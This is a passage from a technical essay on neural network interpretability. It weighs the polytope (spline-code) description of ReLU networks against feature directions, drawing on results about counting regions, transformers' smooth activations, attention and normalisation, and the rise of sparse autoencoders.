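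*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* extends the result to more dimensions. For N units and d ≤ N inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases. As a rule of thumb, the total number of regions is about N^d/d!, roughly the same as for a single layer of N units.

Training could in principle increase the number of regions, so Hanin and Rolnick tried tasks that ought to reward extra ones. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points on a plane. The rule of thumb gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The network started with about that many, and training never raised the count by more than a small factor. They also counted regions along lines through images of handwritten digits, where the expected number is about 96. The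 count stayed close to that throughout training, even when they scrambled some of the labels. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that in some of their experiments shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

The regions are few only relative to the maximum. The rule still raises the number of units to the power of the number of inputs. For twelve layers of 3,072 ReLU units reading 768 numbers, it gives roughly 10¹⁶²⁰ regions, against about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ possible codes. Hanin and Rolnick's results rule out the exponential growth with depth that the folding network shows, but they still leave far too many regions for people to work with.

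### Trying to count them

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, listed every region of some small networks. Starting from one region, they solved one small optimisation problem per unit to test whether the unit's boundary formed a side of that region. They repeated this for the neighbouring region across each such side until they found no new regions. Networks with four layers of 16 units had about 624,000 regions on average with four inputs, and about 5 million with five. For two networks with 128 units and eight or ten inputs, they stopped the search at 8 million regions.

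Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that no fast method can count the regions of every network, even without visiting each one, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. They first had to settle what a region is, because they found six definitions in use. Two depend on which units are on. The other four depend only on the function the network computes, and can treat several polytopes with the same affine map as one region.

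Their results use two standard levels of difficulty. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem.

| Hidden layers | Task | Difficulty | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Decide whether there is more than one region | Fast method exists | All six |
| One | Count the regions exactly | #P-hard | All six |
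| Two or more | Decide whether there are more than K regions, for any fixed K of at least 1 | NP-hard | The four based on the function |
| Three or more | Estimate the count to within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1, for d inputs | NP-hard | The four based on the function |

Estimates are also hard with two hidden layers, although the proven factor is somewhat smaller.

The proof for two layers starts from a logical formula with d true-or-false variables. Each way of setting the variables corresponds to a corner of a d-dimensional cube. Stargalla and colleagues build a network that outputs zero everywhere except in a small bump around each corner that makes the formula true. If no setting makes it true, the output is zero everywhere and the function has one region. A fast way to tell whether a network has more than one region would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a formula can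 be true, which is the classic NP-hard problem.

This network also shows why the two NP-hardness results don't apply to the polytopes that Black and colleagues had in mind. A network can output zero everywhere while its hidden units switch on and off, so it can have many spline codes even though its function has only one region. Deciding whether there is more than one code is trivial, since any first-layer unit with a nonzero weight guarantees a second one. Of the hardness results in the table, only the one about exact counting applies to spline codes.

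These results also cover only the worst case, and the proofs use networks built for the purpose. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that faster algorithms might be possible for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions.

### Nobody needs the whole list

Black and colleagues replied that researchers can work with groups of codes without listing the polytopes. One forward pass gives the code for any input, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that a fast way also exists to check whether any input produces a given code. So looking up a single region is easy, even though counting all of them isn't.

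Exploring the area around a region is also manageable. Gaines and Bi prove that in a network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however many units and layers the network has. For 768 inputs, that is 1,536. In their experiments, regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than this, but each unit can supply at most one, so a region never has more neighbours than the network has units.

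Comparing distant regions is less reliable. Black and colleagues used Hamming distance, but Gaines and Bi point out that a path between two regions may have to cross the same bent boundary several times. With two copies of the folding function t, for example, the inputs 0.1 and 0.9 have the codes 1010 and 1110, which differ in one digit. But moving between them means crossing three boundaries, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because a unit in the second copy switches on and then off again. Gaines and Bi recommend using the smallest number of crossings between two regions as the distance. This is more accurate, but finding it requires knowledge of the regions in between, and Hamming distance was appealing because it didn't require this.

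Listing only the regions that real inputs visit still produces a very long list. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) recorded the codes in a tiny transformer that keeps track of nested brackets. Its vocabulary has only nine meaningful tokens, and each of its two MLP layers has 256 ReLU units. In 220,738 samples, the first layer produced 67,313 different codes and the second produced 145,834. The second layer's regions therefore average about 1.5 samples each, so a researcher has to group them to learn anything general.

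Researchers can also choose coarser regions. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) tracks the regions that a prompt passes through instead of counting all of them. It defines a concept as the set of final-layer vectors for which a particular token gets the highest score. This gives one region per token in the vocabulary, already labeled by that token. Other work has found stable regions in transformers, which are far larger than polytopes and within which the output barely changes.

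A large network has too many polytopes for anyone to compile a complete table of them and their meanings, or to check the network's behaviour one polytope at a time. Researchers can still find the region that contains a particular input, study the neighbouring regions, or group the codes that a dataset produces.

The number of regions can't be a decisive objection, because 1,000 features that can each be present or absent also have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible combinations. That number isn't a problem for directions, since anyone who knows the 1,000 directions can find the vector for any combination by adding the relevant ones, but polytopes have no such rule.

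### The duck on a sunny day

In the forum discussion of the 2022 proposal, one commenter asked how polytopes would help with the simple task of extracting what a set of sunny-day photographs have in common and adding it to a photograph of a duck, to get a duck on a sunny day.

If features are directions, a researcher can try to add the sunny feature to the duck's activation vector. They take the average vector of the sunny photographs, subtract the average for similar photographs taken in dull weather, and add the difference to the duck's vector. None of the sunny photographs has to contain a duck. The method is simple and clear, although it may work badly in a particular network.

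It isn't clear how to make the duck sunnier using polytopes. Sunny photographs of beaches, streets and dogs will fall in different polytopes, and probably in different clusters. The commenter suggested that these photographs might still share a subset of units in the same state, and that one could make the duck sunnier by switching those units in its code to match.

One difficulty is that an edited code may not belong to any region. In the earlier example with units A, B and C, the code 101 belongs to a region but 001 doesn't, so switching A off gives a code with no region. Changing one digit gives the code of a real region only if that region is a neighbour. A layer with 3,072 units and 768 inputs has 3,072 digits to change, but the bound on neighbours allows at most 1,536 per region on average, so on average at least half of the changes give codes with no region. With twelve such layers,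 the share is at least 95%.

Even when the new code exists, it identifies a whole region, but making a picture requires a particular vector. Moving the duck's vector just far enough to reach a unit's boundary leaves that unit's output at zero. Making the picture noticeably sunnier requires moving the vector further in some direction, and the code doesn't determine which direction or how far.

Regions can be combined into unions, as when Ma and Wolfinger define a category such as "pet" as the union of the regions for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. But a union means "dog or cat", and describing the sunny duck requires "duck and sunny". Two polytopes in the same layer never overlap, so no vector can be in a duck polytope and a separate sunny polytope at once. One could define "sunny" as the union of all the polytopes that sunny pictures fall in, do the same for "duck", and take the overlap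 of the two unions. That would work in principle, but each union would contain too many polytopes to list.

Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He explained that the single meaning of a small region could be a combination of features, such as "a duck on water in sunshine". Clustering can find such a region, but it can't split the meaning into its three parts.

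### One active entry

Black and colleagues explained this limitation by treating clustering as a sparse dictionary. An ordinary sparse dictionary can have several active entries at once, but clustering puts each vector in one group, so only one entry can be active. They wrote that this "clearly isn't optimal" for breaking a network's representations into parts.

Consider pictures that each show one of 20 animals, in one of five kinds of weather, in one of ten settings. A dictionary needs 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 entries to describe all of them, while clustering needs 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 clusters.

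Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features, and exactly ten are active on any input. A dictionary needs 1,000 entries, but one cluster per combination requires C(1000, 10), or about 2.6 × 10²³, clusters. If each active feature can also be either weak or strong, the number of clusters grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, to about 2.7 × 10²⁶, while the dictionary stays the same size.

No dataset could fill these clusters. Even without the two strengths, ten trillion tokens of text would supply at most one example for every 26 billion combinations. Almost every combination would be missing from the data, and clustering cannot describe combinations it has no examples of. A dictionary can describe a new combination by adding up entries learned from old ones, as long as the sum is accurate enough.

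In practice, clusters are much coarser than this. The cluster of decimal points in GPT-2 small presumably contains numbers from many kinds of document. It captures one prominent feature and omits whatever else was active at each token. So a researcher who uses clusters must either have impossibly many or accept an incomplete description from each. Some later methods avoid this choice by using several directions inside each region.

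Black and colleagues defended giving every combination of features its own cluster. They argued that this is accurate if their interference claim is right, because each combination then behaves like a separate feature. They added that the interactions almost certainly have some structure, which researchers might be able to understand.

If interference is mostly small, the dictionary's 1,000 entries already give a nearly complete description. If interference is large and has no pattern, an accurate description has something like 10²³ parts, too many for anyone to use. Polytopes would be most useful in the case that Black and colleagues expected, where features interact a lot but in regular ways. Finding those regularities requires a method that breaks combinations into their parts, which clustering doesn't do.

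### Looking for directions in the codes

Sharkey proposed solving this with the dictionary of spline codes mentioned earlier, in which each entry is a set of units that switch together across several layers. If "sunny" and "duck" involved separate units, the code for a sunny duck would combine the two patterns without conflict, which would answer the commenter's question. But Sharkey expected the patterns to share units, in which case adding them would not always work.

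The unit that detected a sleeping dog, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows why regions do not combine. It is off for "dog" or "asleep" alone and on for both together, so adding the first two codes gives 0 when the correct digit is 1. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is on in all three cases, so adding gives 2 when the correct digit is 1. Combining the codes with "or" instead of addition would give the correct digit for the second unit but not the first.

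The inputs to these units add, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The codes fail to add exactly where a unit combines two features, which is where a researcher would most want them to help. A dictionary could handle this with an extra entry for "sleeping dog", or a separate rule for how "dog" and "asleep" interact. But if many pairs and triples need their own entries, the dictionary starts to grow as the list of clusters does.

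Nobody appears to have published a dictionary of this kind in the four years since. The compute needed to collect codes can't be the reason, because every forward pass already determines which units are on. Gaines and Bi mention work that uses codes to cluster inputs, compress data and detect unfamiliar inputs. McCann had codes and sparse autoencoders for the same transformer, which was enough for a small test, but trained the autoencoders on the transformer's activations and used the codes to count regions and describe the affine map in each.

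## Transformers do not divide into clean polytopes

The polytopes described so far come from ReLU layers, which switch abruptly and process one vector at a time. Today's language models have smoother units, attention layers that combine vectors from many positions, and a normalisation step before each layer. None of these is piecewise affine, so the theorem that makes polytopes exact does not cover the models that interpretability researchers most want to understand. Black and colleagues acknowledged that smooth activations would leave polytopes with curved or even blurred edges, and they listed attention among their unanswered questions. If nobody could repair this mismatch, it alone would explain why polytopes have not displaced feature directions.

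### Units that are partly on

GPT-2 and GPT-3 used the activation function GELU, and many newer models use SwiGLU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). GELU multiplies a unit's total u by the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below u. It turns totals of 3, 1 and −1 into about 3.00, 0.84 and −0.16, while ReLU gives 3, 1 and 0.

This small change removes every exact polytope, at any scale. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) points out that gated layers built from such functions are real-analytic. The values of a real-analytic function on any small patch determine its values everywhere, so a layer that was exactly affine on one patch would be affine everywhere, and its units would add no nonlinearity.

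The theory already addressed this four years before the polytope proposal. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) build on their description of a ReLU unit as a choice between two affine functions, 0 when it is "off" and u when it is "on". They assume the unit's inputs come from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each state. ReLU applies only the function for the more probable state, while the soft version averages the two functions, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of "on" is p = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ), so the output is (1 − p) × 0 + p × u = pu.

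| Total u | ReLU's code | Soft code (p) | ReLU's output | Soft output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 |

A setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how soft the choice is. At β = ½ the unit computes the formula above. As β approaches 1 the unit becomes a ReLU, and as β approaches 0 its output becomes u/2, which is linear. For any β between 0 and 1 the unit computes Swish, u/(1 + e^(−ηu)) with η = β/(1 − β), a function that other researchers had found by experiment. GELU is very close to Swish with η = 1.7, or β of about 0.63.

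The spline code then becomes a list of probabilities. Balestriero and Baraniuk note that a hard code doesn't show how close the input lies to a boundary, while the soft code distinguishes a total of 0.1 from a total of 2. But no region has a constant matrix any more, because each unit's row is multiplied by that unit's probability, and the probabilities change as the input moves.

How much the blur matters depends on how many totals fall near zero. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) tested units that are fully closed below −c, fully open above c, and in transition between. When small language models learned c during training, it ended up at about 0.7 to 1.0. With c fixed at 3, a common choice, almost all totals fell in the transition zone, whereas with a width close to GELU's, meaningful shares fell in the closed and open zones. So when the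 width is learned, the transition stays fairly soft, but units are still sometimes fully open or closed.

In practice, hard codes also seem to remain useful when the activation function is smooth. GPT-2 small uses GELU, and Black and colleagues still got meaningful clusters from its codes by recording which neurons had a total input above zero. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) applied the same kind of partition to the MLP layers of large language models, treating it as probabilistic because the gates are smooth, and used it to detect toxic text.

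SwiGLU causes a different problem because its map is not affine even inside a region. Each unit multiplies a Swish gate by a second linear function of the same input. Suppose the gate's input is x₁ and the second function is x₂, and replace Swish with a ReLU to make the boundary sharp. The boundary, at x₁ = 0, is flat. But where x₁ is positive the output is x₁x₂, which is quadratic, so doubling the input from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises the output from 1 to 4. Balestriero and Baraniuk's method of softening the boundaries does not solve this, because the pieces it averages are all affine.

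Ma and Wolfinger offer a more general fix, which replaces each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it on a given set of data. This also works for products, as long as the inputs stay within bounds. The resulting polytopes are exact, but they belong to the approximation rather than the original network, and they depend on the accuracy the researcher chooses. Approximating GELU between −3 and 3 to within 0.001 takes about 60 straight pieces of equal width, and making the error a hundred times smaller takes about 600. A ReLU unit has two states, but a smooth unit could be given 60 or 600, and nothing in the original network determines the right number.

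### Attention multiplies vectors together

Training fixes the numbers that multiply the input in an MLP layer, but an attention layer computes many of those numbers from the input itself. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the running vector at each position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every available key, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The head then uses the weights to average the values. It therefore multiplies together numbers computed from different positions, first in the dot products and again when it multiplies the values by the weights.

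This bends the boundaries even if the head attends only to the highest-scoring token. Suppose the current token has x₁ of some feature, an earlier token has x₂ of another, and the head's score for the earlier token is x₁x₂. If the token that marks the start of the text always scores 1, the head attends to the earlier token when x₁x₂ is above 1. The boundary x₁x₂ = 1 is a hyperbola, which cannot be the edge of a flat-sided region.

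But if x₂ stays fixed at 2, the boundary is x₁ = 0.5, which is flat. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) similarly hold all the keys fixed, let the query vary, and consider the limit in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. The head then divides the space of queries into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can score highest.

They prove that these cells form a power diagram. The more familiar Voronoi diagram assigns every point to its nearest site, as a map might assign every house to its nearest school. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so some sites reach further than others. Here the sites are the keys, and the weight of key k is its squared length:

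‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k

Since ‖q‖² is the same for every key, the smallest weighted distance always belongs to the key with the largest score q·k.

If queries and keys are single numbers and the keys are −1, 1 and 3, a query of 1 equals the second key but scores highest with the third, because its scores are −1, 1 and 3. The third key scores highest for every positive query, and the first for every negative one. The second never outscores both of the others, although its Voronoi cell runs from 0 to 2. If all the keys had the same length, the highest-scoring key would always be the nearest one, and the attention head's top score would depend only on the angles between the query and the keys.

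The query's direction determines which key gets the most attention weight, and its length affects how much that key gets. With ordinary softmax, a query of 1 gives the third key 87% of the weight, and a query of 2 gives it 98%. Attention therefore partly fits the picture of features as directions.

Real softmax never gives one token all the weight, and Su and Liu bound the resulting error. If the top-scoring token leads every other token by at least δ in the usual scaled scores, the head's output lies within D(N − 1)e^(−δ) of that token's value, where N is the number of tokens and D is the largest distance from that value to any other. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 5, the bound is 6.7D, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed D. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of D requires a lead of about 11.5. A token can dominate with a smaller lead if most others score far lower,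 but the guarantee is only strong for heads that put nearly all their weight on one token.

In the small transformer that tracks nested brackets, McCann found a head that counts depth by averaging evenly over all the tokens so far. Removing this head did more damage than removing any other. The winner of its power diagram would be almost meaningless, because every token gets about the same weight. But the head is easy to describe, because an even average is linear. Attention is easiest to describe geometrically when a head picks one token or weights all tokens equally, and harder in between.

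A bigger drawback is that the partition changes with the prompt, because new text produces new keys, which define new cells. A researcher who labelled the cells for one prompt would have to label them again for the next. Su and Liu show that the maximum number of regions also grows with context length. For a model with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, it grows like the 144th power of the number of tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) avoids the dependence on a particular prompt by counting the regions of the piecewise-linear functions that a transformer can approximate. That count measures what an architecture can do rather than what a trained model does.

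### One token's path and the jumps between

Ma and Wolfinger instead start from a transformer whose context is fixed at one token. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention layer becomes a linear map. If the other parts are piecewise linear, the whole model has ordinary polytopes, which are the same for every prompt.

With more tokens, they compare what the attention layer adds to the stream with what it would have added if the token had attended only to itself, and treat the difference as a jump. Suppose the streams are single numbers, 2 for the current token and 6 for an earlier one, and the value and output matrices together multiply by 0.5. If the current token puts a quarter of its attention on itself and the rest on the earlier token, the layer adds 0.5 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6) = 2.5. If the token had attended only to itself, the layer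 would have added 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the jump is 1.5. The vector then continues through the same piecewise-linear network.

Their example is the prompt "The capital of France is". Without attention to the earlier words, the vector for "is" would flow towards some ordinary continuation. Attention moves it into regions from which it flows to "Paris".

This neatly keeps one set of polytopes for all prompts without losing information. But the jumps now contain everything that makes attention hard to analyze. The size of a jump still depends on products of queries and keys, and the polytopes don't explain why the head put three quarters of its weight on the earlier token.

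The split also gives a way to read a vector in the middle of the model. Ma and Wolfinger switch off all later jumps, run the remaining layers, and use the highest-scoring token to label the vector's region. The label is well defined for that vector but may not apply to the whole region, because the top token can change within a polytope without any unit switching, as it could from "cougar" to "cheetah" in the earlier example. Running the model is enough to get the label, without finding the polytope.

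### What normalisation does to length

In the 2022 forum discussion, Nanda suggested that normalisation would favour directions over polytopes because it rescales vectors. If features are directions, he argued, rescaling is harmless, because a rescaled feature is still the same feature. If they are polytopes, rescaling could move the vector into a different polytope. The network can't easily prevent this, because the rescaling factor depends on every feature present.

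Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable and that the researchers had not thought much about normalisation in this context. He said it would be good to know whether the push towards directions was real and strong enough for people to ignore polytopes.

The simplest form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. This divisor is about 3.54 for (3, 4) and 7.07 for (6, 8), so both vectors become about (0.85, 1.13). The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries. That step is linear, and *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains that it can be merged into the neighbouring layers along with LayerNorm's weights and biases. Both methods break the exact polytope picture because they divide by a number that depends on the input.

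Normalisation makes (3, 4) and (6, 8) reach the MLP as the same vector, so every gate there has the same sign for both. In a model without biases, that sign is the sign of w·x, so each boundary is a flat hyperplane through the origin of the residual stream and every region is a cone. A bias curves the boundary, but doubling a vector still never moves it across. Nanda's worry is therefore unnecessary for polytopes drawn in the residual stream just before an MLP layer, because normalisation turns them into bundles of directions, the case Sharkey had allowed for.

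This weakens the scaling claim. Black and colleagues demonstrated it in an image classifier that has no such rescaling. The classifier's normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, so longer activations stay longer. In a transformer, an activation's overall length doesn't affect the next MLP layer.

Length matters again one step later, though, because the layer's output is added to the stream, which still has its original length. Suppose the MLP responds to both vectors by adding (4, −3). Then (3, 4) becomes (7, 1), and (6, 8) becomes (10, 5). Before rescaling, a unit in the following layer with weights (1, −3) has a total of 7 − 3 = 4 in the first case and 10 − 15 = −5 in the second. It is on for the first and off for the second, although both vectors started out in the same direction. Lengthening the stream vector makes later layers' additions change its direction less, and at 100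 times its original length they would hardly change it.

The range claim also holds under normalisation, because a single feature can grow while the others stay fixed. Going from (3, 4) to (6, 4) changes the vector's direction, and the input to a unit with weights (1, −1) goes from −1 to 2, which switches the unit on. A feature's strength relative to the rest of the stream now limits its range. If a feature were alone in the stream, normalisation would remove its strength, since 3 and 6 would become the same number. One commenter suggested that GPT-2 might avoid this with a very large component in one fixed direction. That could work, because if the fixed component is 100, rescaling (3, 100) and (6, 100) to length 1 gives the feature strengths of about 0.03 and 0.06, which almost exactly preserves their original ratio.

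If anything, the interference claim gets stronger. Rescaling (3, 4, 0) to length 1 turns the first two entries into 0.6 and 0.8. If an unrelated feature adds 12 in the third position, the length before rescaling rises from 5 to 13, and the first two entries are rescaled to about 0.23 and 0.31 instead. A unit that adds those two entries and has a bias of −1 therefore switches from on to off. The new feature's direction is orthogonal to the other two, so making feature directions orthogonal can't prevent this kind of interference.

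In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from every GPT-2 model. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, prediction loss rose by only 0.03. GPT-2's "confidence neurons" were inactive in the new models, which suggests that they had worked through normalisation, perhaps by lengthening the stream so that all the token scores shrank together. If so, the original models used the stream's length. The altered models would be good for testing how much of the scaling effect returns without normalisation, but they could not fully settle Nanda's conjecture, because the original GPT-2 models learned their features with normalisation in place.

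### Linear at a single input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to treat the components that don't fit the polytope description as linear for a given prompt. Each is the product of a linear part and a factor that depends on the input. Swish multiplies u by a gate, attention multiplies values by weights, and normalisation divides a vector by a number. Golden runs a prompt, records the gates, weights and divisors, and holds them fixed. The model is then linear, so its output is the sum of each token's input vector multiplied by that token's own matrix.

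This reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary precision, in models from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The accuracy is less surprising than it sounds because, as Golden makes clear, the matrices work only for the exact input that produced them and not for its neighbours. For example, SwiGLU can compute products such as x². Holding one factor fixed at x = 3 gives 3x, which is correct at x = 3 but gives 9.3 instead of 9.61 at x = 3.1. The slope of 3x is 3, while the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6. In a ReLU polytope, by contrast, the frozen map is correct throughout the region.

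"Locally linear" here doesn't mean that the model has a linear region around the prompt, but the matrices are still useful if they show how the model handled that prompt. Golden broke them down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how much each pair contributes, and found that a few pairs accounted for nearly all of the matrices' effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most", and to words connected with bridges and the Golden Gate. Some input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear connection to the prompt. The readable parts of this description are directions, and they describe only one computation, so the method must be repeated in full for every new sequence.

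### Polytopes beside other methods

McCann's bracket-tracking model avoids most of these problems because it has ReLU units, no biases and only 104,448 parameters. Few transformers are likely to suit polytope analysis better. McCann examined it with five methods: inspecting the weights, training sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries, intervening on components, listing the MLPs' polytopes, and writing a specification of the algorithm.

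The polytope analysis revealed one mistake in a hand-written specification, which had given the MLP only 15 units. The tens of thousands of on/off patterns didn't fit such a simple mechanism, so the final version keeps all 256 units in each layer. McCann concluded that the MLPs distribute computation across many units instead of using one for each feature. The other two disagreements, both about the attention heads, were resolved using different methods.

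The specification does use boundaries. The first MLP receives an estimate of how deeply the brackets are nested and uses ReLU thresholds to sort it into nine categories. This is very close to what Black and colleagues had in mind, with units switching where the meaning changes. Still, the explanation a person can follow involves one quantity and a few thresholds. The list of patterns showed that the implementation was complicated but didn't provide that explanation.

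The study's main finding came from analyzing feature directions. McCann trained copies of the model from different random starting points and applied one copy's sparse autoencoder to another's activations. The autoencoder reconstructed them less accurately than if it had always guessed the average activation. After a single rotation of the activation space, it worked almost as well as it did on its own model. Rotations also restored most of the performance when autoencoders were transferred between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters.

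The weights matched much less closely. Even after the best alignment McCann found, they differed considerably between copies of the bracket model, most of all in the second MLP layer. Those weights determine where the polytope boundaries lie, so the copies probably share many directions, up to a rotation, but divide the space differently. If so, an account based on directions would carry over from one copy to another more easily than a list of polytopes. The evidence is indirect. The search may have missed a better alignment, and even after the rotation, individual dictionary entries fired in only partly similar patterns.

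### How much the poor fit matters

Polytopes can in principle be used on transformers, but they fit poorly. Soft codes handle smooth gates, holding the keys fixed gives attention flat-sided cells, and normalisation often makes the regions simpler. But these repairs don't combine into one exact partition that holds for every prompt. A researcher has to choose between blurred regions, regions that hold for one context, regions of a model that imitates the transformer, and a matrix that holds for a single input.

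This inexactness is a bigger problem for polytopes than it would be for directions. Exactness was a large part of the reason to use polytopes even though they are so hard to work with, whereas nobody adopted directions for being exact. When both descriptions are approximate, the case for polytopes has to rest on their usefulness.

Polytopes fit transformers poorly, but that is probably not the main reason few researchers use them. They describe ReLU networks exactly, and there is little sign that they caught on there either. Even in McCann's small ReLU model, most of the explanation came from other methods, and the polytopes improved it.

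## Sparse dictionary methods gave researchers something to use

Two months after posting the polytope paper, Conjecture called the practical utility of polytopes "negligible" in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). Conjecture credited the paper with a new perspective on neural networks but admitted that it gave no clear way to interpret one. Conjecture measured progress in interpretability by "new affordances", meaning concrete things that researchers can do after a breakthrough that they couldn't do before.

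Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) met that standard within a year, which largely explains why the field kept using feature directions. But a method can become popular without correctly describing how networks work, and since 2025 researchers have found SAEs less useful than early results suggested.

### A change of course at Conjecture

The retrospective is a weak test of polytopes, because Conjecture was nearly as critical of everything else it had done that year. It thought most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it wanted results of the "woah, that really works" kind. It also said polytope research might lead to something useful later. Two months is also a short time in which to judge an idea that its own authors found hard to reason about.

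The retrospective is better evidence about why the work stopped. Conjecture thought it had spent too long polishing the paper and had polished its research partly to impress funders. It was switching from long projects to short experiments it would publish quickly, and because it had limited money, it wanted to concentrate on a single agenda.

Before the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They described the results as preliminary and said they were sharing them early so that others could start extracting features. In the polytope paper, Black and colleagues had already called a sparse dictionary a crucial step, but they had proposed looking for it in the spline codes. For the new report, Sharkey looked for it in the activations themselves.

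Most of the report is about artificial data. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few of them at a time. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. They then trained an SAE on the sums without giving it the directions. They were slightly surprised that its dictionary entries closely matched the true directions, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than it needed to be. The results on a small six-layer language model looked so different from those on artificial data that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

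### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a particularly simple version of the method. Sharkey was a co-author. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a direction of length 1, and c lists how strongly each direction is present. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

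loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first part is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second part penalizes ‖c‖₁, the sum of all the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger α gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose x is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Using (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strength 1 each rebuilds x exactly, with a total strength of 2. The diagonal alone also rebuilds x, with a strength of about 1.41. If α is 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and about 0.14, so the loss is lower with the diagonal.

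That is the right choice if the diagonal represents a single concept. But suppose the horizontal direction means "duck", the vertical one means "sunny", and the two often occur together in the data. The SAE still gets a lower loss by having a separate "sunny duck" entry. So an SAE can have a low loss without finding the features the network uses.

The method scales well because it is simple. An SAE has one hidden layer, and gradient descent, which also trains the network itself, can train it on one batch of vectors at a time. Training requires only the vectors, so researchers don't have to record which units were on or work out which regions are neighbours. The vectors can come equally well from ReLU units, smooth units or the residual stream.

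Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several older dictionary methods at Anthropic before choosing SAEs for *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because SAEs could handle very large datasets. Another reason was that a powerful search algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the next part of the network could plausibly extract any feature that the SAE can.

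### The first dictionaries for language models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 write a description of it from examples, then had a language model use the description to predict where the feature would fire in other text. The SAE features scored higher than directions from older methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis, one of the older methods, did about as well, and in the final layer SAEs gave almost no improvement.

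They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" and changed the name it predicted by copying in feature strengths from a similar sentence about someone else. This took fewer changes with SAE features than with principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

In one of their examples, the single residual stream dimension that best represented apostrophes had different meanings at different strengths, as Black and colleagues would have expected. An SAE feature for apostrophes fired mostly on apostrophes, especially when it fired strongly, and its weaker activations were on similar things such as other punctuation. So at least some of the apparent change in a direction's meaning with strength comes from choosing a bad direction.

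Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 ReLU units. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they published pages where anyone could browse the results. A rater scored a sample of the units and a sample of features from a dictionary of 4,096. The median unit scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, which meant the rater had a confident and consistent explanation.

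Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction remained. The 4,096-feature dictionary kept 79% of it, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. They warned against taking these percentages too literally, partly because the last few per cent may involve very many rare features.

This layer used ReLUs, so spline codes describe it exactly. The poor fit between polytopes and modern transformers therefore can't explain why Anthropic looked for directions here. Bricken and colleagues gave a reason close to the argument about combining features. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with model size, and they saw no way to understand it without splitting it into parts that people can study separately.

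The features that Bricken and colleagues found were also imperfect, with explanations that matched strong activations better than weak ones. The researchers suggested that some learned directions might be at a slight angle to the real ones, which would make them respond weakly to other things.

### A list that other people can use

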